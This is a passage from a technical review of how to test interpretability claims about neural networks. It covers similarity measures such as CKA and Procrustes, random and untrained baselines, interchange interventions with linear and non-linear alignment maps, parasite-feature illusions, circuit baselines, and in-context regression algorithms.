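Universality can't be expected to reach 1, because when Mahner and colleagues repeated the approximation for the same model from different starting points, the median agreement was 0.84. They also ran the analysis on random numbers, the pixels of the photographs, and untrained versions of all 79 architectures in the collection.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Mean universality |
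|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Random numbers | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

The score for random numbers is slightly above zero because about 5% of chance matches pass the threshold, and the matches that fail count as zero, so they don't cancel out those that pass. Untrained networks barely exceed this floor when compared with trained models, scoring 0.047. But they agree with one another (0.223) about as well as trained models do (0.196). The small difference between these two averages means little because they cover different collections. The 0.196 alone is therefore not enough to attribute the trained models' agreement to learning. The evidence for learning is the 0.047, because it shows that trained models converge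 on different dimensions from those that untrained networks share.

At this depth, the dimensions that trained models share have almost nothing in common with the main dimensions of the pixels, so correcting for input similarity by subtracting pixel similarity would probably change little. The correction may matter more in early layers, where the inputs should have the strongest influence. Trained models had a mean universality of 0.377 a tenth of the way through the network, though Mahner and colleagues warn that values from different depths are relative to different reference sets. They tested untrained networks only at the layer before the output, so it is unclear how much of the agreement in early layers comes from training.

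Mahner and colleagues also asked whether models with more universal dimensions are better at predicting data from monkeys and people. The monkey data were recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that responds to objects. The human data came from an odd-one-out task, in which participants picked which of three images was least like the others.

| | Trained models | Untrained networks |
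|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between predicted and recorded activity in monkeys | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Correlation of a model's universality with its success in monkeys | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Mean accuracy on human choices (guessing gives 0.333) | 0.438 | 0.352 |
| Correlation of a model's universality with its accuracy on human choices | 0.76 | 0.67 |

For untrained networks, universality here means agreement with other untrained networks. It has no detectable relation to how well they predict the monkey recordings, but it correlates with better predictions of human choices. Mahner and colleagues suggest that architecture and image statistics may produce some shared dimensions that matter for human judgements. The effect is small in absolute terms, because the average untrained network beats guessing by only two percentage points. Even so, a correlation between universality and human behaviour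 is not enough to show that the shared dimensions were learned.

### Testing the measures on known cases

When measures such as CKA and RSA disagree about the same two networks, researchers need cases with a known answer to choose between them. In an influential early test, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer of another copy. A good measure should give the highest similarity to the layer at the same depth. Guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time.

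They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using activations from four points within each of 12 sublayers. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four points.

| Measure | Image network (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
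| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2 | not tested |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| CKA with steep fall-off | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| CKA with medium fall-off | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| CKA with gradual fall-off | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

SVCCA applies CCA only to the directions with the most variance, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. In the last three rows, the similarity between two inputs falls off with the distance between them, over a length scale of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 times the median distance.

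The result for the image network did much to establish CKA, but in the transformers CCA does at least as well as linear CKA at most of the four points. Layer width may explain the difference. Chance scores for CCA and regression rise with width, and the image network's layers varied greatly in size, while the transformer layers were all equally wide. A measure that gives wide layers higher scores will pick the same few layers every time, which would also explain why one version of CCA did worse than guessing.

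Passing this test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a measure could succeed by detecting properties fixed by the architecture rather than anything the networks learned. Matching layers have the same position in the same architecture, so in a convolutional network their units respond to image patches of the same size. Running the test on untrained copies would show how much accuracy the architecture alone provides.

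Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, required a similarity score to fall when a change to a representation alters what the network can do with it, and to stay level when it does not. One test deletes principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most, next most, and so on) and checks whether the score falls in step with the accuracy of probes for the task. According to the summary in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024), CKA responded mainly to the top few components, and Procrustes distance was more reliable.

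Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a benchmark that combines both approaches. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use the networks' predictions. They check whether pairs of networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, or in their answers to individual inputs. The other four use networks that differ by design:

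- Some networks learned the true labels and others learned labels that were partly or wholly random.
- Some networks could rely on a shortcut, an artificial feature added to the training data that gives away the label.
- Some networks trained on more heavily altered copies of the data than others.
- Layers of one network should become less similar the further apart they are.

In the first three of these, a good measure should score networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups.

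These tests can favour different measures. The counting network and a network that compares the objects pair by pair give identical answers to every input of the simplified equality task. A measure that gave them a low similarity score would be correct about their algorithms, but a test based on predictions would count that score as a mistake. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general ground truth for similarity, and that differences in predictions may come from the final classifier instead of the representation. The tests with random labels and shortcuts are more relevant to claims about algorithms, because they vary how a network arrives at its answers.

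### Which parts of a representation determine the score

The dependence of CKA on the top components follows from its formula. Let λᵢ be the variances of the principal components of one representation and μⱼ those of the other, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be the correlation, over the inputs, between component *i* of the first and component *j* of the second. As Kornblith and colleagues show, linear CKA can be written as

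CKA = Σλᵢμⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ² / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμⱼ²)

The score weights each match between components by the product of their variances. If both representations share two components, and one has a tenth of the other's variance in each representation, it contributes a hundredth as much.

Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens when a researcher replaces component *k* of a representation with random noise of the same variance, then compares the result with the original. They included a relative of CKA called normalised Bures similarity (NBS), which adds up variances without squaring them. The scores are approximately

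CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ

A third score, angular Procrustes, is 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS), and it falls steeply as soon as NBS drops below 1. Suppose a layer encodes only image brightness, which accounts for 90% of its variance, and the variable the algorithm needs, which accounts for 10%. Replacing that variable with noise destroys everything relevant to the algorithm, but CKA between the original and altered layers is still 0.99, while NBS is 0.90 and angular Procrustes is 0.71.

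Variables like the equalities are especially easy to miss in this way. In the wide random layer above, an object has more than five times the variance of an equality and about 50 times that of the answer, so simple variables dominate even before training. Replacing the left equality with noise in such a layer would leave its CKA with the original at 0.992. Training can change these proportions, but a network need not give a variable more variance just because its output depends on it, since the next layer can amplify a weak signal with a large weight.

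In trained networks too, agreement can be confined to the large components. Kornblith and colleagues examined the layer before the output in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The layer had 64 units, but the networks shared only about ten directions, as many as there are classes. However, in their study of universal dimensions, Mahner and colleagues measured how much worse their approximation of a model's similarity table became when they left out one dimension. The loss in accuracy had almost no relation to how universal the dimension was. Dimensions peculiar to one model therefore shape its geometry about as much as shared ones do, and a similarity score for the whole representation reflects both.

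#### Noise with a high score

Analysing a formula can only reveal possible failures, so Cloos and colleagues built representations that score highly for the wrong reasons. For recordings from each of five monkey experiments, they started with a matrix of random numbers the same size as the recordings. They adjusted the numbers step by step until the matrix's similarity score with the recordings was close to 1. Along the way, they trained probes to read the monkeys' task variables from the adjusted numbers.

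In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. Probes on recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze, could decode which of the two the monkey was attending to. Cloos and colleagues optimised random numbers for similarity to the recordings, measured by CKA or by regression scored on the data used to fit it. Probes on the optimised numbers never became as accurate as probes on the recordings, even when the similarity score was near 1. Regression scored on held-out data could fail in the same way, depending on its settings.

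The failure did not occur on all the recordings. On some of the others, probes did better on the optimised numbers than on the recordings themselves, and Cloos and colleagues could not explain why. Trained networks also do not arise by optimising a similarity score, so the experiment cannot show how often a real model gets a high score without encoding the task variables, but it does show that the score alone cannot rule this out.

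A fixed threshold for the similarity score would not help. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which probes on the optimised data reached 90% of the above-chance accuracy of probes on the recordings. For recordings from the prefrontal cortex during a similar task, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for those recordings and above 0.8 for recordings from the frontal eye field.

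The optimised numbers matched the components of the recordings in an order that depended mostly on the components' variances. Replacing the recordings with random numbers whose components had the same variances gave nearly the same curves. The optimised numbers had to match the low-variance components at much lower scores on angular Procrustes than on CKA. When Cloos and colleagues optimised two measures at once, they found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score for the data they examined, but not vice versa.

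Cloos and colleagues also compared the two sets of dot-task recordings with recurrent networks trained on the task. The choice of similarity measure changed which networks appeared most like the brain area, and whether the networks beat baselines made by modifying the recordings. A researcher who tries several measures and reports the most favourable one is therefore selecting a result without correcting for the selection, as when picking the best layer.

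### What a high score can show

A high CKA score is weak evidence that two networks compute the same function. For example, two small linear networks each have a hidden layer with two units. In both networks, one unit holds object *c* multiplied by ten. The second unit, which the output copies, holds *a* in one network and *b* in the other. The hidden layers have a CKA of 0.9999, but the networks compute entirely different functions.

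A high score that clearly exceeds those of shuffled pairings is good evidence that two representations have related geometry in their high-variance directions. If it also exceeds the scores of untrained pairs, training has probably made the networks more alike. Neither result shows that the networks share a particular variable of an algorithm, unless that variable accounts for much of the variance.

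Researchers can check this by replacing the variable with noise in one of the representations and computing the score again. If the score drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the original score depended on the variable. If it drops only to 0.89, it would have been nearly as high without the variable, so it is no evidence for the algorithm. Researchers can also compare the network with the geometry that the algorithm predicts, which focuses the comparison on the variables of interest. This is the comparison used in the example where the untrained layer scored 0.13, or 0.58 after the correction.

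### What a low score can show

Suppose two linear networks both return *a* + *b*. One has hidden units for *a* and *b*. The other has the same two units plus a third that holds 10*c* and doesn't affect the output. The networks compute the same function in the same way, but their CKA similarity is 0.014. Penalising large weights during training would prevent such a mismatch, in this case by removing the unused unit.

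A low score is therefore evidence against a shared geometry, but only weak evidence against a shared algorithm. A positive control makes it more informative. Suppose ten networks known to carry out the algorithm, trained from different starting weights, score about 0.9 with one another, and a new network scores 0.3 with all of them. The new network's geometry lies outside the range that this algorithm and training procedure usually produce. The network may still carry out the same algorithm, but with its variables at a different scale or alongside a large component that the rest of the network doesn't use.

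## Controls for tests that intervene on the network

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a variable, which neither a probe nor a similarity score can do. But it also produces false positives, since even networks with random weights pass the test if the alignment map is flexible enough.

### One swap, step by step

Suppose the objects in the equality task are numbers. The base input, which the researcher will alter, is (1, 2, 3, 3). The source input, which supplies the new value, is (5, 5, 7, 8).

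| | *a* equals *b* | *c* equals *d* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | False | True | False |
| Source | True | False | False |
| Base with the source's left equality | True | True | True |

Under the algorithm, the swap should change the answer from False to True. The answer is False for both original inputs, so a network can't pass by giving the source's answer.

The researcher runs the network on the source input and saves one layer's activations, then runs it on the base input up to the same layer. The alignment map turns both sets of activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the left equality. The researcher copies those coordinates from the source to the base, applies the inverse map, and runs the rest of the network.

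An AND network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the map matters. It answers True when its two hidden activations sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives (1, 1), so the network should answer True. But copying the source's first hidden activation into the base gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network wrongly answers False. If we first rotate both pairs of activations back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and reversing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88, so the network answers True.

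Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the rotation with the highest interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the algorithm's answer. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, then draws many pairs of base and source inputs. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a version that learns only the few directions that make up the variable's subspace.

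Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains on the algorithm's answers, so a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is partly the result of fitting. Geiger and colleagues reported an IIA of up to 1.00 for the equality network, but they measured it on the training data and took the best of three runs. Later work usually tests the learned map on swaps that were not used in training.

### The score of a network that ignores the swap

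Many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If the base and the source have the same left equality, swapping it makes no difference to the algorithm. A network that ignores every swap and simply answers the base input correctly will get all of these right. If the left equality is true for a share *p* of inputs, drawn independently, this network's IIA on swaps of the left equality is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

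| How the inputs are drawn | *p* | IIA of a network that ignores the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Each equality is true half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Objects drawn at random from 3 shapes | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Objects drawn at random from 10 shapes | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Objects drawn at random from 50 shapes | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Two other worthless strategies get the same scores. One always answers True, and the other copies the whole layer from the source, so the network answers the source input. Chance-level IIA therefore depends on how the researcher samples the inputs, and readers cannot interpret an IIA without knowing the sampling method.

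*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* made each equality true half the time. A third of its swaps changed the left equality, a third the right, and a third both, so a network whose answer never changed in response would score 0.50. Researchers can also report IIA separately for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not, because with ten shapes, a network could get a seemingly high overall IIA of 0.91 by making only half of the required changes.

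### Swapping the ingredients of a variable

Even a perfect IIA does not show that the network has computed the variable by the layer where the researcher intervenes. Suppose the researcher intervenes on the input and copies both *a* and *b* from the source. Any network that solves the task will then compare the source's *a* and *b*, and its answer will match the algorithm's. The IIA for the left equality is therefore 1 at the input, where the network has not yet compared *a* and *b*.

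Geiger and colleagues tested whether the subspace that DAS had found for the left equality contained a smaller subspace carrying the identity of the first object. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to look for the smaller subspace. In the equality network this reached an IIA of only 0.50 or 0.51, which suggests that the original subspace holds a comparison rather than the object's identity.

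The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, on sentence pairs that differed in a single word. The hypothesised variable, whether the first word implies the second (as "taxi" implies "car"), reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. However, half of its subspace carried the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the subspace that had seemed to represent a relation between the two words stored the words themselves.

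### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

The maps so far have been rotations, but causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, allows any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that the test then becomes empty. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as with sentences or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
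- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with a perfect IIA.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1. It also reports that no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same activations in the trained equality network.

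The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first gives each input a code, a list of numbers any one of which identifies the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Suppose the base (1, 2, 3, 3) has the code (17.1, 17.2, 17.3) and the source (5, 5, 7, 8) has the code (42.1, 42.2, 42.3), with the first number representing the left equality. Replacing the base's first number with the source's produces (42.1, 17.2, 17.3), which is not the code of any ordinary input.

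The inverse of the map has to turn this mixed code into activations, which can be chosen freely. The code shows that the left equality comes from the source and everything else from the base, so the algorithm's answer must be True. The inverse therefore maps the code to activations that make the network answer True and that are not already used for anything else. Defining the inverse this way for every mixed code makes every swap succeed.

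Here the map performs the entire comparison, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give both answers. The same construction works for any other algorithm, so perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) under an unrestricted map is no evidence for one algorithm over another.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. The map in the proof is an enormous lookup table, which training might never find and which might not work on new inputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether the problem arises in practice.

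### Random networks that pass the test

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn non-linear maps. On the trained equality network, rotations worked well only in the first layer, while the non-linear map reached nearly perfect IIA in all three.

In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of equality networks with random weights, compared with 50% by chance. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they can't solve the task.

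The paper also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a sentence-completion task. In each sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, as when Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to Juana. The model has to supply the recipient's name, which ends the sentence. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them after training, though less well than before.

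Using the same input as both base and source can reveal that a network cannot do the task. The swap then changes nothing under any invertible map, so the network gives its ordinary answer and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals the network's task accuracy. Random pairs of inputs almost never include such swaps, so a map can produce a high IIA even when the network cannot do the task. Researchers should report task accuracy next to IIA and treat an IIA well above it as a sign that the map has supplied part of the solution. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found that even linear maps sometimes produced an IIA above the network's task accuracy.

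The complexity of the map needed for a good alignment changed with training. The largest model, Pythia-410M, began to learn the task around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training proceeds |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | High for much of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
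| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |

The eight-layer map gives no information about what the model learned. The simpler maps do, because their success depends on training.

### Controls that follow

One control is to plot IIA against the complexity of the map for both the trained network and random networks. If a linear map scores 0.95 on the trained network and 0.55 on random networks, the difference is due to training. If an eight-layer map scores 1.00 on both, this higher score is no evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm.

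The random networks must have the same width as the trained one. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS with rotations on random networks that were at chance on the equality task. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the 16 input dimensions. This supports their conclusion that DAS cannot construct new behaviour from random structure, but only for narrow networks. A wide random layer has many non-linear features, and DAS can find a rotation that isolates useful ones. The researcher has to train a new map for each random network, and can then use the Monte Carlo test described earlier to get a *p*-value.

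*A wrong algorithm.* The same search can also be run with an algorithm that the network is known not to use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* did this with a task on three pairs of objects, where the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs matches too. The And-Or-And algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then returns True if either check succeeds. The And-Or algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then returns True if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The paper trained a separate network to carry out each algorithm and tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the IIA in the second layer, where chance was about 0.50.

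| Network trained on | Map | IIA for its own algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | Perfect | About 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | Non-linear | Close to perfect | Close to perfect |
| And-Or | Linear | Perfect | About 0.65 |
| And-Or | Non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |

Only the linear map distinguished the algorithms. Even with that map, the wrong algorithm scored well above 0.50, presumably because the two algorithms have much in common. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.70 on this task would be above chance but no better than a wrong algorithm can achieve.

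*New inputs.* In the sentence-completion task, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When the test sentences used entirely different names, even the non-linear map failed on the random Pythia-410M. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the random network had probably learned to handle particular names, since nothing in random weights relates a new name to the old ones.

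Testing on new inputs does not always reveal when the map is solving the task without the network. The equality networks received new random vectors in every test, and the random networks still scored over 80%. Perhaps the map had learned to compare two vectors, a rule that works for any vectors. The test inputs therefore need to differ from the training inputs in a way that the map could not handle on its own, and it may be hard to know in advance which differences would meet that requirement.

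A map can also be too weak to fit a false algorithm, which makes the test look more reliable than it is. The algorithm that carries the identity of the first object forward stayed at around 50% on the trained equality network, even with the non-linear map. However, when trained on 1,000 swaps instead of 1,280,000, the map reached over 99% on those 1,000. It could memorise the small set but not the large one, so the low score was at least partly due to the map's limited capacity and was not clear evidence against the algorithm.

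### The case for linear maps

The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to rotations or other linear functions. A linear map cannot compare two objects, so if swapping a linear subspace changes the answer correctly, something other than the map must have made the comparison. The next layer of a network also takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can readily use a variable that is stored linearly.

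There is some evidence that networks store variables linearly. The linear map's IIA on Pythia-410M followed the model's ability to do the task. In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Some variables, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension. The days lie on a circle, but a linear map can still isolate it because the circle lies in a plane.

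Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which the search might otherwise help to test. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them non-linearly, and a linear search would miss this. In the third layer of the equality network, rotations score about 0.50 and non-linear maps score close to 1. Either the network has already merged the two equalities into its answer and the non-linear map reconstructs them from other information, or the network still holds them in a non-linear form. IIA cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

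*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no general solution. It leans towards the linear hypothesis for the sentence-completion task but cannot justify this preference formally. It recommends a linear map when there is independent reason to believe that the variable is stored linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, as they do with probes.

### Illusions in linear subspaces

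Linear maps have their own problem, an illusion that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parasite Features* that the illusion combines two directions in a layer. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other affects the output but is dormant, meaning it does not vary with the input. Swapping a direction halfway between the two can change the output as predicted.

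Suppose a layer has three units:

- *w* holds the left equality as 1 or −1, and the next layer uses it.
- *u* holds a copy of the left equality that nothing reads.
- *d* is 0 for every ordinary input, but the next layer would add twice its value to *w*.

A researcher swaps the value along the diagonal direction between *u* and *d*. If *u* is −1 in the base and 1 in the source, the swap moves both units by half the difference, so *u* becomes 0 and *d* becomes 1. The next layer then receives −1 + 2 = 1, the source's value. Every other swap works too, so the IIA is perfect. But the swap does not change *w*, the only unit through which the left equality normally affects the answer.

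Wu and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind DAS, replied the same year that a direction need not be an illusion just because later layers ignore part of it. Suppose a network stores the left equality in two units and the next layer uses only the first. The activations then vary along the diagonal between the units, so the diagonal is a natural place to locate the variable, even though the next layer ignores half of it. They also argued that whether a direction counts as an illusion depends on how researchers define causality and evaluate the intervention.

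Both sides seem right about their own kind of case. The two examples suggest that researchers can tell the cases apart by swapping only the part of the direction that later layers read. In Wu and colleagues' case, swapping the first unit alone still changes the answer. In the illusion, later layers read only *d*, which is 0 in both inputs, so swapping it does nothing. The full swap in the illusion also sets *d* to 1, which is another warning sign because *d* never has that value on ordinary inputs.

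#### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues found a broader version of the problem, in which neither direction has to be dormant or unread. A parasite feature links two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a feature if the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough relative to the distance needed to change the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

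One demonstration used a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). The map was a rotation followed by a free linear transformation of two dimensions. In the language model Pythia-1B, swapping the resulting feature made the verb follow the subject's gender. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

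That rule is implausible, so Sutter and colleagues also tested a plausible one, carrying a one from the units to the tens, as people do when they add 27 and 64. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier work with rotations had not found a variable for the carry. Using the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a feature that controlled the tens digit as predicted.

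Two controls suggest that the model doesn't use this feature to add. The first compared deleting the two-dimensional subspace with deleting random subspaces of the same size.

| Deleted from the layer | Accuracy on sums (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1 |
| The subspace found for the carry | 98.8 |
| A random subspace (average of ten) | 99.12 |

About 45% of random pairs of digits add up to more than 9, so a model that could no longer track the carry should make far more mistakes. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that language models can compensate for deleted components, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

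The second control used a wrong algorithm, in which the carry signal changes the sum by amounts other than ten. The same kind of map could produce this effect too. Addition doesn't involve such a variable, so the effect must come from the map and from directions that happen to be available.

Sutter and colleagues also plotted how the output changed across the two-dimensional subspace. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, the two directions could be aligned. A researcher can make this plot whenever the variable has two values. Perpendicular directions are evidence, but not proof, that the two are unrelated.

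### Circuits compared with random circuits

Researchers also make causal claims about circuits, which are small sets of a network's components thought to produce a behaviour by themselves. To test a circuit, they disable the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains. The natural baseline is a random set with the same number of components.

A circuit's size matters because larger circuits are more likely to work by chance. Suppose that five of a network's 100 components are essential for a task. A random circuit of 90 components includes all five 58% of the time, so the success of a proposed circuit that large would prove little. A random circuit of ten components includes all five only about once in 300,000 tries.

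Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Some of these tests compare the circuit with random ones. Of the six circuits they examined from earlier research, those built into a network by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

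Outperforming random circuits is an easy test for a small circuit to pass. In the example above, nearly all random circuits of ten components fail, so a proposed circuit with only four of the five essential components might still do better than almost all of them. The comparison can rule out a circuit that works only because of its size, but it can't show that the circuit is complete.

### Several explanations for one network

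More than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to check all the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They could also align several algorithms with the same network, and the same algorithm with different parts of it.

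The simplified equality task, in which every object is 0 or 1, shows how this can happen. The answer is True when the number of ones is even, so comparing *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* gives the same answers as comparing *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*. If a layer only stores the four objects, swapping the units for *a* and *b* gives a perfect IIA for the first algorithm, and swapping the units for *a* and *c* gives a perfect IIA for the second. The two explanations use different variables, but no interchange intervention on this layer provides evidence for one over the other.

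In this case the check for ingredients shows that each subspace splits into two separate objects. The layer has not computed any equality, so neither algorithm describes what it has done so far, though a later layer might favour one of them. Some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore come from tests that are too weak, but stronger tests would not remove all of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map is not unique even for a given network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

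How much it matters whether an explanation is unique depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to predict how the network responds to certain interventions can use any explanation that predicts those responses correctly, but claiming that the network uses one algorithm and not another requires evidence that separates the two. Even a unique alignment would not be enough to support that claim, because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, it could still be a parasite feature.

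## Rival algorithms and networks whose algorithm is known

Random networks can be used to show that training raised a score, but not that one algorithm fits better than another. For that, researchers also need a rival algorithm as a baseline, as in the earlier test of And-Or against And-Or-And, and they have to give it the same analysis and the same freedom to fit. The rivals must also differ in something besides their answers, such as how quickly the error shrinks from layer to layer or which inputs get confident answers.

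### Regression from examples in a prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many study it in small transformers trained only on linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of *x* and *y*, where *x* is a list of numbers and *y* is a weighted sum of those numbers. The coefficients of the sum, *w*, change with every prompt, so the transformer has to infer them from the pairs before it can predict *y* for a final *x*.

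The best-known hypothesis is that the transformer runs gradient descent internally, starting with coefficients of zero and repeatedly shifting them in the direction that most reduces the error. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can compute one such step with a fixed number of layers. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, proposed that each layer performs one step. They trained attention-only transformers on simple regression tasks and found that the transformers either behaved much like models fitted by gradient descent or had weights that matched a construction designed to perform it.

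A proof that a transformer can run an algorithm is no evidence that a trained transformer runs it, because rival algorithms may have such proofs too. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that a transformer can run iterative Newton's method with one layer per iteration, plus a fixed number of extra layers. Let *X* be the matrix with one example *x* per row, *y* the list of their answers, and *S* = *X*ᵀ*X*. The exact least-squares coefficients are *S*⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y* when *S* has an inverse. Newton's method improves a guess *M* at that inverse, while gradient descent improves the coefficients directly, with step size η.

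Gradient descent: *w* ← *w* + η*X*ᵀ(*y* − *Xw*)

Newton's method: *M* ← 2*M* − *MSM*, with *w* = *MX*ᵀ*y*

The two methods approach the same solution at very different speeds. Let *s* be the eigenvalue of *S* for one principal direction of the examples, which is large if the examples vary a lot in that direction, and let *m* be the eigenvalue of *M* for the same direction. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η*s*. Each iteration of Newton's method squares the error, because 1 − *s*(2*m* − *sm*²) = (1 − *sm*)². If *M* starts as η times the identity matrix, *k* iterations leave an error of (1 − η*s*) to the power 2*ᵏ*, the same as 2*ᵏ* steps of gradient descent.

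Suppose η is 1 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, so that the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is 100. Gradient descent needs 459 steps to reduce the error in the weak direction to 1%, while Newton's method needs nine iterations. Fu and colleagues start *M* from a multiple of *S*, which changes these numbers, but each Newton iteration still squares the remaining fraction of the error. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) notes that the number of iterations gradient descent needs, and therefore the number of layers, is proportional to the condition number.

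Fu and colleagues treated a transformer's layers as iterations so that they could compare it with each method step by step. They fitted a new output layer to each layer to get its predictions, and used two measures of similarity.

- *Similarity of errors.* For each position in a prompt, they recorded the error in the prediction made from the earlier examples. They then took the cosine similarity between the transformer's list of errors and the algorithm's.
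- *Similarity of induced weights.* They kept the examples fixed, asked for predictions on many new values of *x*, and fitted coefficients to those predictions. They then took the cosine similarity between the two sets of coefficients.

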